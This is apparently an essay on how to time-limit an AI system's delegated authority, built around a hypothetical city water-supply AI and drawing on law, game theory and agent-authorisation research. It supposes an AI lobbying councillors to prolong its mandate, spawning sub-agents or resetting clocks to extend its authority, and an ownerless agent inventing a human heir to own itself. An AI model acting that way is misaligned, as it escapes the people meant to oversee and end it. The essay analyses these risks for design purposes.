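A reset is anything that restarts the term. Suppose the council's resolution gives authority for "ten years from installation", and the supplier installs a new model every January. The 2027 model has authority until 2037, the 2028 model until 2038, and so on. When the thirty-first model takes over in January 2057, its authority runs until 2067. The system has by then held authority for thirty years, and throughout that time an official could truthfully have told a resident that the mandate had a ten-year limit.

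If a term lasts T years and a replacement restarts it every r years, the time remaining never falls below T − r. Here that is 10 − 1 = 9 years. The authority would run out only if the supplier went ten years without replacing the model. Shortening the term to five years wouldn't help, because the supplier would still replace the model before the term ended. A six-month term would expire between models, but the council would then have to vote twice a year on the system's authority over the water supply.

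Writing an end date into the grant solves this. The authority then ends on 1 January 2037, whichever model is in use. A model installed in January 2034 has it for three years, and one installed in December 2036 has it for a few weeks. Only a new decision by the council can extend the authority.

Resets can also happen by accident. In 2033 the council might raise the limit on repair contracts and, because it's tidier, re-enact the whole mandate. If the text still reads "ten years from the passing of this resolution", the mandate now lasts until 2043, although nobody debated the extension. Amendments should keep the original expiry date unless the council expressly votes to change it.

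Backups cause a more technical version of the problem. After a failure in 2039, an engineer might restore both the old model and an old list of permissions that still marks its mandate as "active". Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, address this by numbering each period of a grant. When the grant ends, a central register moves on to the next number. The number never goes down, even after recovery from a crash, and a new grant requires a separate decision. A system restored in 2039 would present the old number, and the register would show that that period had ended. This works only if the register survives independently of the AI system. If the city keeps both on the same servers, one backup could return both to their old state.

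### Sub-agents

The water system might create a purchasing agent to buy electricity, and that agent might use another to compare bids. If each new agent got its own ten-year limit, the water system could extend its authority by creating another agent in its last week.

To prevent this, a sub-agent's authority must expire no later than its parent's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gets this result by defining an agent's authority as the unexpired powers that the agent and every member of the chain above it hold. The idea comes from older work on computer security, in which the holder of a permission can pass on a weaker version of it but never a stronger one.

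An agent's authority ends on the earliest end date in the chain of grants leading to it. The council's grant to the water system ends in 2037. The system gives the purchasing agent authority until 2030, and the purchasing agent tries to give the bidding agent authority until 2033. The bidding agent's authority ends in 2030, the earliest of the three dates. Similarly, a tenant with three years left on a lease can't grant a five-year sublease.

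Most sub-agents need far less time than that. In an example from Ibrahim and Li, a user, Bob, lets an agent read a folder for one hour. The agent can read it only while Bob's delegation is valid and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation, so it loses access if the hour runs out or someone removes the session. Tying the limit to a running instance works well for an hour's work under a longer grant, but poorly for a ten-year limit. Ibrahim and Li also allow a limit on the length of the delegation chain, so the council could let the water system create sub-agents but forbid them to create any of their own.

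The rule is harder to enforce if the parent's mandate ends early. If the council revokes the whole mandate in 2028, the purchasing agent's permission will still carry the 2030 expiry date, and a supplier who checks only the date will accept its orders for two more years. Ibrahim and Li propose that the system recheck the entire chain at every request, which detects an early ending as long as the connection to the records works. If the connection fails, the system falls back on the expiry date.

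Some agents also work for more than one principal. The agent that schedules pipe repairs might also schedule hydrant repairs for the fire department under a separate grant. When the water mandate expires, shutting the agent down would interrupt legitimate work for the fire department, but leaving it running might let it continue water jobs under the fire department's grant. Zhu and Wang allow a job to continue only if a different, current grant alone is enough to authorise it. The job must go through a new authorisation check unaltered. A hydrant repair would probably pass, but replacing a water main would fail unless the fire department had authority over water mains.

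### Decisions that outlast the mandate

When the mandate ends, the system can no longer make new decisions, but its old ones remain in force. Suppose it signs a fifteen-year electricity contract in December 2036. It had authority on that day, so the contract would normally bind the city until December 2051, almost fifteen years after the mandate expired. The time limit restricts when the system can sign a contract but not how long the contract lasts, just as the perpetuities rule restricts when an interest vests but not its duration.

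The last year of a mandate is therefore the riskiest for long commitments. A supplier that expects to lose the work in 2037 has reason to want a long maintenance contract in 2036, and its system may recommend or sign that contract. The council could bar the system from signing anything that runs more than a year past the end of its mandate. In January 2034 the longest contract it could sign would last four years (three years of mandate plus one), and the council would have to approve anything longer itself. The drawbacks are that long contracts are sometimes cheaper and that councillors would have to read a few of them.

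Physical systems are harder to limit by date. Over ten years the AI system might order new pumping stations with no manual controls, because it never needs them. The stations would still be there in 2037, making it difficult to give the work to anyone else. If the system has demolished an old reservoir, the end of its mandate won't bring the reservoir back. Zhu and Wang state that ending an agent's authority doesn't undo completed actions, reverse physical consequences or erase information that someone has already seen. The council therefore has to keep decisions with lasting effects out of the mandate from the start, or require a human signature for each one.

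### Winding up

Some work will be unfinished when the authority expires. A crew may have a road dug up, an invoice may be due that Friday, and the pumps must keep running. To cover this, the council can include a winding-up authority in the original grant. This is a small, separate permission to finish listed tasks within a short period, such as thirty days.

A distinction from Zhu and Wang helps in deciding what belongs on the list. For each action, they look for the last decision after which it can go ahead without further permission. If the contractor accepted a repair order on 30 December, that point has passed and the repair can proceed. If the order is still waiting for the system's approval on 1 January, the system can no longer approve it, but an operator can approve it under their own authority or cancel it.

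At midnight, without exception, the system should stop signing or extending contracts, creating sub-agents, giving existing sub-agents new powers, and changing which district loses water first in a shortage. During the thirty days it may keep the pumps on the existing schedule until operators take over, pay bills that were already due, and hand over records and passwords. Operators must be able to overrule it throughout. It must not be able to extend the thirty days, because then it would have a standing mandate again. Someone other than the system has to check that its work has stopped.

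That check is harder than it sounds. Zhu and Wang describe a case that closely fits the water system. Before shutdown, an agent puts a message in an outside company's queue and makes a reservation there. The person in charge then cancels the task and gets an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's access token, and sees that its program has closed. All three signs suggest that the agent has stopped, but the company has already accepted the message, and a worker at the other end can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

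The solution has two steps. First, the central register ends the grant, so no one can issue new authority under it. Then each outside company sets up its own barrier and refuses any later action that depends on the expired grant. Actions the company accepted before setting up its barrier may finish, but the company has to account for each one.

Zhu and Wang tried this in 17 test scenarios without any real outside companies. Two runs used cancellation alone, and one ended the central grant but put up no barriers. In all three, an action the agent had scheduled earlier still went through. Two runs with both steps blocked it, as did one run after a restart and one in which an out-of-date process tried to act. The tests are few, and Zhu and Wang designed them, so they show that the failure is possible and that the barrier can stop it, but not how often agents in actual use leave work behind.

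The second step is easier with a planned expiry than with a sudden revocation, because the council can tell every supplier years ahead to refuse the system's orders from 1 January 2037. The council still needs a complete list of those suppliers, including any that the system's sub-agents found. Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: the authority has stopped, it has not stopped, or nobody can tell. If a supplier can't say which orders are still open, the verdict is that nobody can tell, and under their method it doesn't change just because thirty days have passed.

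## A fixed number of years

The council's grant ends on 1 January 2037 because somebody chose a ten-year term. Nobody has yet given a reason for measuring the term in years or for choosing ten of them, though measuring in years is easier to defend than the number.

### The case for a date

The argument for using calendar time is that anyone can read a date, the AI delegate can't change it, and people can agree that it has passed without first settling any disputed facts. If all of this is true, the authority ends on that date even if the council, the supplier and the operators would each rather not raise the subject.

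The first premise needs little defence. A resident who has seen the resolution needs only a calendar.

A system that runs the city's servers may be able to extend its own authority by setting back the clock from which software reads the date. Someone else, such as the bank or electricity exchange that receives the system's orders, should therefore keep the clock that determines when its authority ends. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, class acting beyond a legitimate time frame as "elevation of privilege", alongside overspending a budget. On that view, a bank should refuse a late order for the same reason it refuses one that is too large. *HDP* (2026) describes a protocol for recording which human authorised an agent. Its tokens (small signed files that carry a permission) include an expiry time in milliseconds, but the protocol leaves enforcement to each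 application.

Shareholder proxies, which authorise someone else to vote a shareholder's shares, show the value of the third premise. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Guidance on Drafting Proxies* (2023) reports a bankruptcy case in which a creditor had used a proxy to change how a company was run. The court upheld the creditor's actions and explained that a proxy can last for a number of years or until an event, such as the satisfaction of a judgment. The end of a fixed number of years is harder to dispute than such an event, because two parties can argue for a long time over whether someone has satisfied a judgment.

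A date therefore passes three of the five tests for a substitute for a lifespan: the holder can't move it, anyone can read it, and it runs out by itself. The other two tests, whether the length of the term suits the risk and whether it keeps pace with the people affected, depend entirely on the number of years chosen.

### Terms in use

The credentials that agents present to other software have the shortest terms. An HDP token lasts 24 hours by default. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) treats token lifetimes of several hours to several days as a weakness, because a thief who copies a token can reuse it, for instance to repeat a hotel booking. One of the protocols it examines recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them.

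These terms limit the damage from theft, but they don't limit how long a mandate lasts. If the water system's software fetched a new 24-hour token every morning, it would use about 3,650 of them in ten years without any councillor noticing. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a related design, in which a sub-agent's authority expires within a fixed window after its parent agent stops signalling that it is running. This is a good way to stop orphaned software, but the signal only shows that the parent is still running, and the council may have forgotten about both agents. Short credentials are useful, but the mandate still needs its own end date.

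Proxies last longer. Under the Delaware Code, nobody may vote a proxy more than three years after its date "unless the proxy provides for a longer period", so three years is only the default. In the creditor's case, the court's example of acceptable wording was a proxy that "shall expire on the latest date permissible under such applicable law". A drafter who knows that phrase never has to think about the three-year limit again, and Leach made the same complaint about the perpetuities rule.

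California is stricter with nonprofit corporations. According to the National Law Review, their proxies last 11 months unless the document provides otherwise, and never more than three years. The default is 11 months because people usually collect proxies for an annual meeting, and this way the authority runs out before the next one. A council could similarly end an AI system's authority a few months after an election, when new members have to look at the city's commitments anyway.

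Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits how long some AI certificates last. The maximum is five years for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I), and four years for a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). The provider can ask for further periods of the same length, each after a re-assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left these limits unchanged, since it amends Articles 43 and 50 but none in between. It did delay duties under the Act, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than planned.

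A certificate confirms that a system meets certain requirements, but doesn't give it authority over a water supply. The council's system may not even need one. It would probably fall under Annex III, which covers safety components in the supply of water. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers in that category to assess their own systems, without the approved outside body that issues certificates. Without a certificate, the four-year limit doesn't apply. In practice, the limit for Annex III currently concerns biometric systems, such as face recognition.

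The longest term comes from a thought experiment. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a slightly superhuman AI system, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, that would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out what they wanted. One of its built-in goals was to "cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI" within 200 years. He called the number somewhat arbitrary and said he included it for convenience of discussion. When asked what would happen afterwards, he replied that he had no idea and that this was the whole point.

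Under that wording, the Nanny would hand power to another AI system, not back to people. Nobody else could enforce the handover against a system that controlled the robots, so the second premise fails completely and the 200-year limit is only as reliable as the Nanny's goals. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised this kind of worry, suggesting that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any powerful AI system friendly. Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) describes the purpose without a date, as a delay that is either permanent or lasts until humanity understands better how to proceed, and people could disagree about when that point has been reached.

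| Arrangement | Term | Default or maximum | How it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDP token | 24 hours | Default | A new token |
| California nonprofit proxy | 11 months, or up to 3 years if stated | Default, then maximum | A new proxy |
| Delaware proxy | 3 years | Default | Wording that provides for longer |
| EU certificate, Annex III | 4 years | Maximum | Re-assessment |
| EU certificate, Annex I | 5 years | Maximum | Re-assessment |
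| AI Nanny | 200 years | Maximum | A more intelligent AI takes over |

The EU's certificates are the best model in the table for the council. Four or five years is short enough for someone to remember why the grant exists, clever drafting can't extend the maximum, and someone other than the system has to do the work of continuing the grant.

### A century in ten years

All these numbers rest on the assumption that a year will bring roughly as much change in the future as it did in the past. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this assumption may be wrong. Human research effort grows by a few per cent a year. If AI systems take over much of research, the total effort could grow far faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress could arrive within a decade. As an illustration, they imagine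 the discoveries of the last hundred years squeezed into the ten years after 1925, with people first walking on the moon in 1929.

A ten-year grant passed in 1925 would have been less than half over by then. For longer terms, the amount of progress depends on how long the fast period lasts. The table shows how many years of progress at the old pace would fit in each term if progress ran ten times faster, either for the first ten years only or throughout.

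| Length of term | Fast for ten years only | Fast throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 100 |
| 21 years | 100 + 11 = 111 | 210 |
| 90 years | 100 + 80 = 180 | 900 |

The perpetuities rule's twenty-one years would contain more than a century of progress even on the cautious assumption. The American reformers' ninety years, based on a six-year-old's life expectancy, could contain as much progress as the world has made since the 1120s. To keep the amount of progress in a term constant, the council would have to divide the term's length by the speed-up. With a tenfold speed-up, a term meant to contain 21 ordinary years of progress would last 21 ÷ 10 = 2.1 years.

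Nobody knows in advance what to divide the term by, and MacAskill and Moorhouse may be wrong. But a term that is too short is less harmful than one that is too long. If the council sets a two-year term and progress stays at its usual pace, it holds about ten votes in 21 years when one would have been enough. If it sets a 21-year term and progress speeds up tenfold, by the end of the term the system is running the water supply on instructions that are out of date by about 210 years of progress at the usual pace. The shorter term may stop being the safer choice if councillors get so used to the votes that they no longer read the briefing papers.

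Much of the city won't speed up. Pipes will corrode at the usual rate, droughts will come in summer, and a councillor's term will still last four years. That is a fair reason to keep counting in years for decisions about pipes, but it counts against long terms, because the council won't speed up either. A council that meets monthly has 120 meetings in ten years, however fast research moves. If change comes ten times faster, each meeting has to deal with what used to be ten months of change instead of one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that human institutions would have to make more big decisions without any more time to make them.

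So the objection is stronger against long fixed terms than against fixed terms in general. Anyone who thinks the forecast has even a modest chance of being right has a reason to prefer a term of two or four years to one of twenty-one, and no good reason to consider ninety.

### Authority that goes stale before its date

A term can also be too long in an ordinary decade. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "authorization decay" for authority that was valid when given but has since become stale, excessive or unclear. The agent may have finished the task, or the user may have changed the instructions. The permission hasn't expired, so a system that checks only the expiry date still accepts it.

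Suppose that in 2027 the council tells the water system to protect the north of the city in any shortage, because the hospital is there. In January 2031 the hospital moves south. The mandate has six years left, and following it could now cut off the hospital.

Authority can also become out of date within an afternoon. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which someone authorises the purchase of one item and two agents each have permission to buy it. Each agent stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. In the city's case, an agent could buy a second pump that nobody had asked for, using a permission that had not expired. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before ordering, so the other agent has nothing left to buy.

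A time limit gives less protection when a system acts quickly. *AI Identity* (2026) calls ordinary token expiry too coarse for agents, whose actions can spread through a chain of tools before any sensible expiry time would stop them. A system that places one order a second places 3,600 in an hour, so even a one-hour credential allows an expensive mistake. Limiting the number or value of orders can reduce the loss in a way that an expiry date can't.

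Surapani and colleagues would check several things besides the date, including how long the task has been running, when someone last approved it, how often the agent has used the permission, and whether anyone has revoked it. An action that was fine as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth. Their category comes from a narrative review of 89 sources, so it describes one way authority can fail but doesn't measure how often that happens.

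Changes to the agent raise the same problem. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an old authorisation still covers a system whose model, memory or task has changed. It criticises the common practices of granting access for a whole session without rechecking it and of asking the user to confirm every action. It proposes that the user instead set a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority. The authority in use can vary beneath that ceiling as circumstances change, but nothing that happens while the agent runs can raise the ceiling. The user can include an end date in the ceiling.

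*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests using version numbers to withdraw stale approvals, much like the numbered grants of Zhu and Wang. The number changes whenever the authority changes, even if the grant is still running, and approvals with the old number fail. A second number covers cases where the overall authority is the same but the grounds for particular approvals need to be rechecked. If the council rewrote its list of priorities after the hospital moved, any order still waiting under the old list would fail. But somebody would first have to notice that the hospital had moved, because version numbers don't detect such changes.

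More frequent checks would catch more of these cases, up to a point. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests get tired of them and give broad, lasting approvals to make them stop. Such approvals recreate the standing mandate by accident. It seems better to ask a human only about decisions where a mistake would do harm, such as the order in which districts lose water, and to rely on the expiry date alone for meter readings.

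A fixed end date can come too early as well as too late. On 1 January 2037 the city might be dealing with a burst main or a dry reservoir, and the thirty-day winding-up authority would not cover new decisions about either. EU law offers a precedent for a limited extension. When an approved body that certifies AI systems loses its status and another takes over its work, national authorities may extend the affected certificates by three months at a time, up to twelve months in total. The council could do the same in emergencies, provided that its members declare the emergency themselves. The cap matters more than the steps, because a city that has put off training its operators will always be able to find an emergency to justify another extension.

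### A known last year

Everyone, including the supplier, can see the end date. That creates a temptation to sign long contracts in December 2036, and it can also change behaviour much earlier.

Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each year the supplier either maintains the system properly and reports its faults, or cuts corners. The council either pays on time and shares its plans, or takes advantage of the supplier where it can. If both behave well, each gets 3 points for the year. If both behave badly, each gets 1. If only one behaves badly, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

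In the tenth and final year, each side scores more by behaving badly, whatever the other does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other behaves well, and 1 instead of 0 if the other behaves badly. Both sides can work this out, so they know the tenth year will go badly whatever they do in the ninth. Good behaviour in the ninth year therefore gains them nothing in the tenth, and they behave badly in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighth year, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. If both sides follow it, each scores 10 points over the decade, although each could have scored 30 if both had behaved well.

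The result changes if neither side knows which year will be the last. Let *p* be the chance, each year, that the arrangement continues for another, and suppose that each side behaves well until the other cheats and then never trusts it again. Permanent good behaviour is worth

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *p*).

Cheating now is worth 5 this year and 1 in every later year that takes place:

5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

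Multiplying both by (1 − *p*) gives 3 for good behaviour and 5 − 4*p* for cheating. Good behaviour does at least as well when *p* is 0.5 or more. (The sum treats a point next year as worth as much as a point today. Impatient players need a higher chance of continuing.)

People don't reason all the way back from the last round, at least at first. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) combined earlier experiments with a new one. Subjects came to cooperate until some late round and then stop, and they stopped earlier as they gained experience. That should worry a city whose supplier has been through the end of many contracts, because the council may be going through its first contract ending.

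A real supplier also has reasons to behave well that the ten-year game leaves out. It has a reputation with other cities, and it may hope for a new grant in 2037. Both give it something to lose in the final year, but mainly where people can see its work, so maintenance that nobody will inspect until 2039 is the most likely to suffer. The council can keep the fixed end date and still reduce that risk by inspecting the network in the eighth year, holding back part of the supplier's fee until a year after the grant ends, and having the operators run the pumps themselves for a week now and then.

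### Random end dates

Given this calculation, a more radical remedy would be to choose the last year by chance, so that no one knows it in advance. Each January the city clerk could hold a public draw with a fixed probability of ending the mandate. Pedro Dal Bó tested the principle in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). His subjects cooperated more when a random device decided whether the game continued than when they knew the number of rounds, even though the expected length was the same.

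Replacing the reformers' ninety years with a 1 in 90 chance of ending each year keeps the mandate's average length the same but makes its actual length vary widely. The chance that the mandate survives any one year is 89/90, so the chance that it ends within ten years, the council's present term, is 1 − (89/90)¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance that it is still running after 200 years, the term of Goertzel's Nanny, is (89/90)²⁰⁰, which is also about 11%.

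| Chance of ending each year | Average length | Ended within 10 years | Still running after 50 years | Still running after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 90 | 90 years | 11% | 57% | 11% |
| 1 in 20 | 20 years | 40% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 years | 65% | 0.5% | Practically none |
| 1 in 2 | 2 years | 99.9% | Practically none | Practically none |

Every row meets the condition for cooperation, since even the last has a 0.5 chance of continuing. A tiny yearly chance of ending therefore has no added benefit for cooperation. If the council wants a random ending, a yearly chance of 1 in 10 is far better than 1 in 90.

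Even then, the 1-in-10 rule leaves about a 35% chance that the mandate outlasts the ten years the council originally had in mind. The obvious fix is to add a final date, say after thirty years, which the mandate would reach only about 4% of the time. In theory, this brings the problem back, because any known last round, however unlikely, is enough to start the backward reasoning. Judging by the experiments, though, real people would probably take a long time to reason back from a date they hardly expect to see.

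The practical drawbacks look more serious. A draw gives up much of the calendar's appeal, since residents can find out whether the mandate has ended but not when it will. Electricity sellers would want to know whether their customer will exist next year. Operators would have to be ready each January to take over the pumps. That readiness would make the city safer under any kind of term, but the council could get it by ordering an annual drill and keep the fixed date. A lottery for control of the water supply would also be hard to explain to voters.

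### Systems with no preference about length

Like its supplier, an AI system might misbehave. It might act to prolong its mandate, simply because most goals are easier to reach with more time. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a way to remove that motive in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the whole course of events from the start of an agent's run to its shutdown. A POST agent can prefer a good ten-year run to a bad one, but it has no preference between any ten-year run and any twenty-year run.

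Having no preference between two things is different from rating them equally. An agent that rated the two runs equally would prefer the longer one if a small bonus were added to it, but a POST agent would still have no preference. Many people feel this way about two careers, and a slightly higher salary in one doesn't make them prefer it.

Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. For example, suppose the water system scores 10 for its work if the mandate ends in 2037 and 20 if the council extends it to 2047. Lobbying councillors would raise the chance of an extension from 10% to 90%, but would take time from useful work and lower the score by 1 point either way.

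- An ordinary maximiser expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 without lobbying and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18 with it, so it lobbies.
- An agent that ignores the probabilities compares 9 with 10 for the short run and 19 with 20 for the long one. Lobbying is worse in both, so it gets on with the pumps.

Thornley and colleagues tested a training method for this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Small agents moved around grids collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The reward shrank when an agent repeated a run length it had often chosen before, so the best policy was to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible each time. The agents learned to do both. In later work, Thornley's group applied the method to larger reinforcement-learning agents and to language models, and reported that the behaviour carried over to situations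 outside the training set. These results are encouraging, but choosing at random between short and long games is very different from giving up control of a city's water supply.

Some critics doubt that gaps in an agent's preferences would last. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with such gaps has a reason to commit in advance to choices that fill them. Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a decision rule that protects the agent from exploitation and, he argued, lets at least some of the gaps survive. It is still unclear who is right about a capable system under real training.

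A bigger problem for the council is that a POST agent won't give up anything to avoid prolonging its run, just as it won't give up anything to prolong it. Suppose the pumping stations without manual controls are cheaper to build. The agent orders them because they save money whether the mandate ends in 2037 or 2047. They also make an extension more likely, but the agent ignores that effect because of its preferences. Removing the wish for a longer mandate therefore doesn't stop the council from becoming dependent on the agent, and the council still needs a rule that new stations have manual controls.

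The proposal also concerns shutdown, but the water system may keep running after its mandate ends, perhaps for another city, so the training would have to define length as the duration of the authority. The training would not change the supplier's preferences, since the supplier still earns more from twenty years than from ten.

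## Turnover among the people who granted the authority

Under a turnover measure, a mandate ends when a stated share of the people who granted it have died or left, rather than after a fixed number of years. A fixed term reflects changes in who lives under the mandate only if somebody guessed the right number of years.

The grant has to settle who counts as a grantor, what counts as leaving, and how many have to go. For the water system, the grantors could be the twelve councillors in office on 1 January 2027 or the city's 60,000 adults. Leaving could mean dying, losing office or moving away. If the council chose councillors, loss of office and a share of one half, the mandate would end when the sixth of the twelve left. (The perpetuities rule, which waits for the last measuring life, is much slower.)

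Counting people matters because the grantors who remain can remember why they gave the system its powers and notice when those reasons no longer hold. Once most of them have gone, most people in the city are living under a decision they didn't make.

### A single principal

With one principal, the share can only be all or nothing, and the law already uses this measure. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law, a principal's death ends an agent's authority. An agent in this sense has to be a person, and Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, rules out machines and computer programs even when they serve as intermediaries. The rules therefore don't strictly govern an AI system, but they are the most developed answers to what should happen when the person behind a mandate dies.

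Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat an AI agent's access to a user's accounts as one way for the user to exercise rights they already have. This implies that the agent's access should end when the user's rights do.

Lawyers have disagreed about when a person's death ends the authority they granted. Suppose Maria lets an AI system manage her savings. She dies on Monday, and on Wednesday the system buys $5,000 of shares because nobody has told it. In *Weber v. Bridgman* (New York, 1889), the court treated an act under a power of attorney as void because the principal had already died, even though the other party didn't know. The previous Restatement, quoted in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, also ended authority at death whether or not the agent had notice, with some exceptions. Under that rule, Wednesday's purchase is probably void.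 Under the current Restatement, the authority ends only when the agent has notice of the death, so the purchase binds Maria's estate. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) similarly protects anyone who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of the death.

The newer rule is fairer to sellers, and it works well for human agents, who usually learn of the death within days, but software may never be notified. If Maria's family doesn't know the system exists, it could keep trading for years, and every trade might bind the estate if courts applied the newer rule to software. It is also unclear what would count as notice, such as whether a cousin's condolence email would be enough if the system sorts Maria's inbox. Maria could avoid that dispute by stating in the mandate that it ends when her executor submits a death certificate, and by telling her executor about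 the system.

Mental incapacity makes this harder. An ordinary power of attorney ends when the principal loses capacity, but the principal can make it "durable" so that it continues. Both kinds end when the principal dies. Under Michigan's Act, neither kind lapses with time unless the document provides for it, so a durable power that Maria signs at 40 can still be in force when she is 95.

A dead man's switch suspends the mandate if the principal hasn't responded for, say, ninety days. It should involve a person who can tell death from incapacity, such as a daughter whom the system contacts after thirty days of silence. Otherwise the switch would stop the system not only after Maria's death but also if she were in a coma, when she most needs someone to pay her bills. A durable power ends at death and continues through incapacity, but the system gets no reply in either case.

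Some powers survive the death of the person who granted them. A borrower may give her lender the power to sell her shares if she doesn't repay, and under the Restatement her death doesn't end that power if the debt continues after it. She normally can't revoke the power, because it exists to protect the lender. A supplier that lends a city money for new pumps might ask for a similar right to keep its AI system running them until the city has repaid the loan. The council would do better to offer some other security, because the AI system's mandate could otherwise last as long as the debt.

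### Agents that outlast their users

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine what happens if nobody ends an agent's mandate. Their agent runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. It earns money by trading and pays for its computing from its own digital wallet. When its owner dies, nothing on the blockchain changes, so the wallet keeps paying. But nobody checks or corrects the agent's behaviour, which comes to depend on what keeps it funded. If the money runs out, the agent stops, but anyone can restart it by adding money to the wallet, even decades later.

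The paper is design fiction, but some of the technology exists. Hu and Fangting point to Spore.fun, a project begun in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and issue digital tokens to fund themselves.

As a remedy, Hu and Fangting propose a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. After proof of the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote for a new steward, and if the vote fails, the agent goes into common ownership. They then attack their own proposal. A thief could forge a death certificate and take a living owner's agents, and someone who profits from an agent could hide its owner's death. Worse, a contract that transfers valuable property when a named person dies gives somebody a reason to kill that person. In the final round, an agent uses bought identity documents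 to invent a human heir and gains ownership of itself.

Inheritance keeps a human name attached to the agent, but it lets the mandate continue under an heir who never granted it. It seems better to end the mandate at death and let the heir grant a new one if she wants the agent. People would still be tempted to fake or hide deaths, though less so when there are more grantors. One death among 60,000 adults barely changes the count, while on a council of twelve that has already lost five members, the sixth departure can decide whether the mandate ends.

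*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent's authority starts when the person who granted it dies. The person signs an "agentic will" while alive. After the death is verified, the agent starts up with the money and memories the person left it and carries out the will indefinitely. In a working prototype, people draft and rehearse these wills without activating them. One participant wanted an agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones.

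That request is harmless enough. But no relative or court could change the agent's instructions, and only a procedure the dead person had agreed to could shut it down. Hu and Long acknowledge that earlier arrangements of this kind relied on living trustees and that the perpetuities rule limited them. Their agent has neither restraint, so it restores dead-hand control in nearly its original form. Under one of their rules, an authenticated sign of life from the principal overrides all evidence of death, and that rule is worth copying for any mandate that depends on a death.

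### When a sponsor leaves the firm

At work the principal is normally the employer, so an agent's authority doesn't legally end when the employee who set it up resigns. Firms still need somebody to answer for the agent. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a system for managing agents' accounts, each agent should have a human "sponsor" responsible for its access and for decisions about its future. According to one Microsoft page, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager if the sponsor leaves the organisation, but another lists the transfer as a task that an administrator selects, so it is unclear how automatic this is. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without notification workflows the transfer happens "silently".

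This ensures that the agent always has a sponsor on record, but after one or two departures the sponsor may be someone who has never heard of it. The agent keeps the same access when its sponsor changes. If each sponsor has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that the original sponsor is still there after five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Firms can also avoid sponsor turnover altogether by making a group the sponsor. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) permits groups with "dynamic membership", in which a rule selects the members, for example everyone in the water department. Every member could leave over ten years without the sponsor changing.

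According to entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a tracker of Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft has a trial policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy only affects inactive agents, so an agent that runs every night could keep running for years after the last person who wanted it had left.

A turnover rule would instead suspend the agent when its sponsor leaves, until the new sponsor grants the authority again. If nobody does, the firm has to end the agent's current session and also remove its identity and permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an identity that is revoked but not removed may keep its registration and trusted connections, and so remain a dormant threat.

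### Jefferson's nineteen years

When a whole public grants the authority, no single death can end the mandate, so somebody has to decide how many deaths are enough. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson tried to derive the answer from first principles in six steps.

1. "The earth belongs in usufruct to the living." People may use land and its produce during their lives, but they have no natural right to leave their debts on it when they die.
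2. A society's rights are the sum of its members' rights, so one generation can't leave its debts to the next either.
3. A generation can therefore bind itself only for as long as it lasts. If everybody turned 21 on the same day and died together 34 years later, they could borrow for 34 years at the start and for one year at age 54.
4. In a real society people die every day. A generation's term therefore starts when it makes a decision and ends when most of the people who were adults on that date are dead.
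5. According to a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon, this takes 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years.
6. Public debts, laws and constitutions therefore all expire after 19 years. Enforcing them for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

By this argument, the city's grant of 1 January 2027 would expire at the start of 2046. Jefferson also argued that laws need to expire even if people can repeal them.

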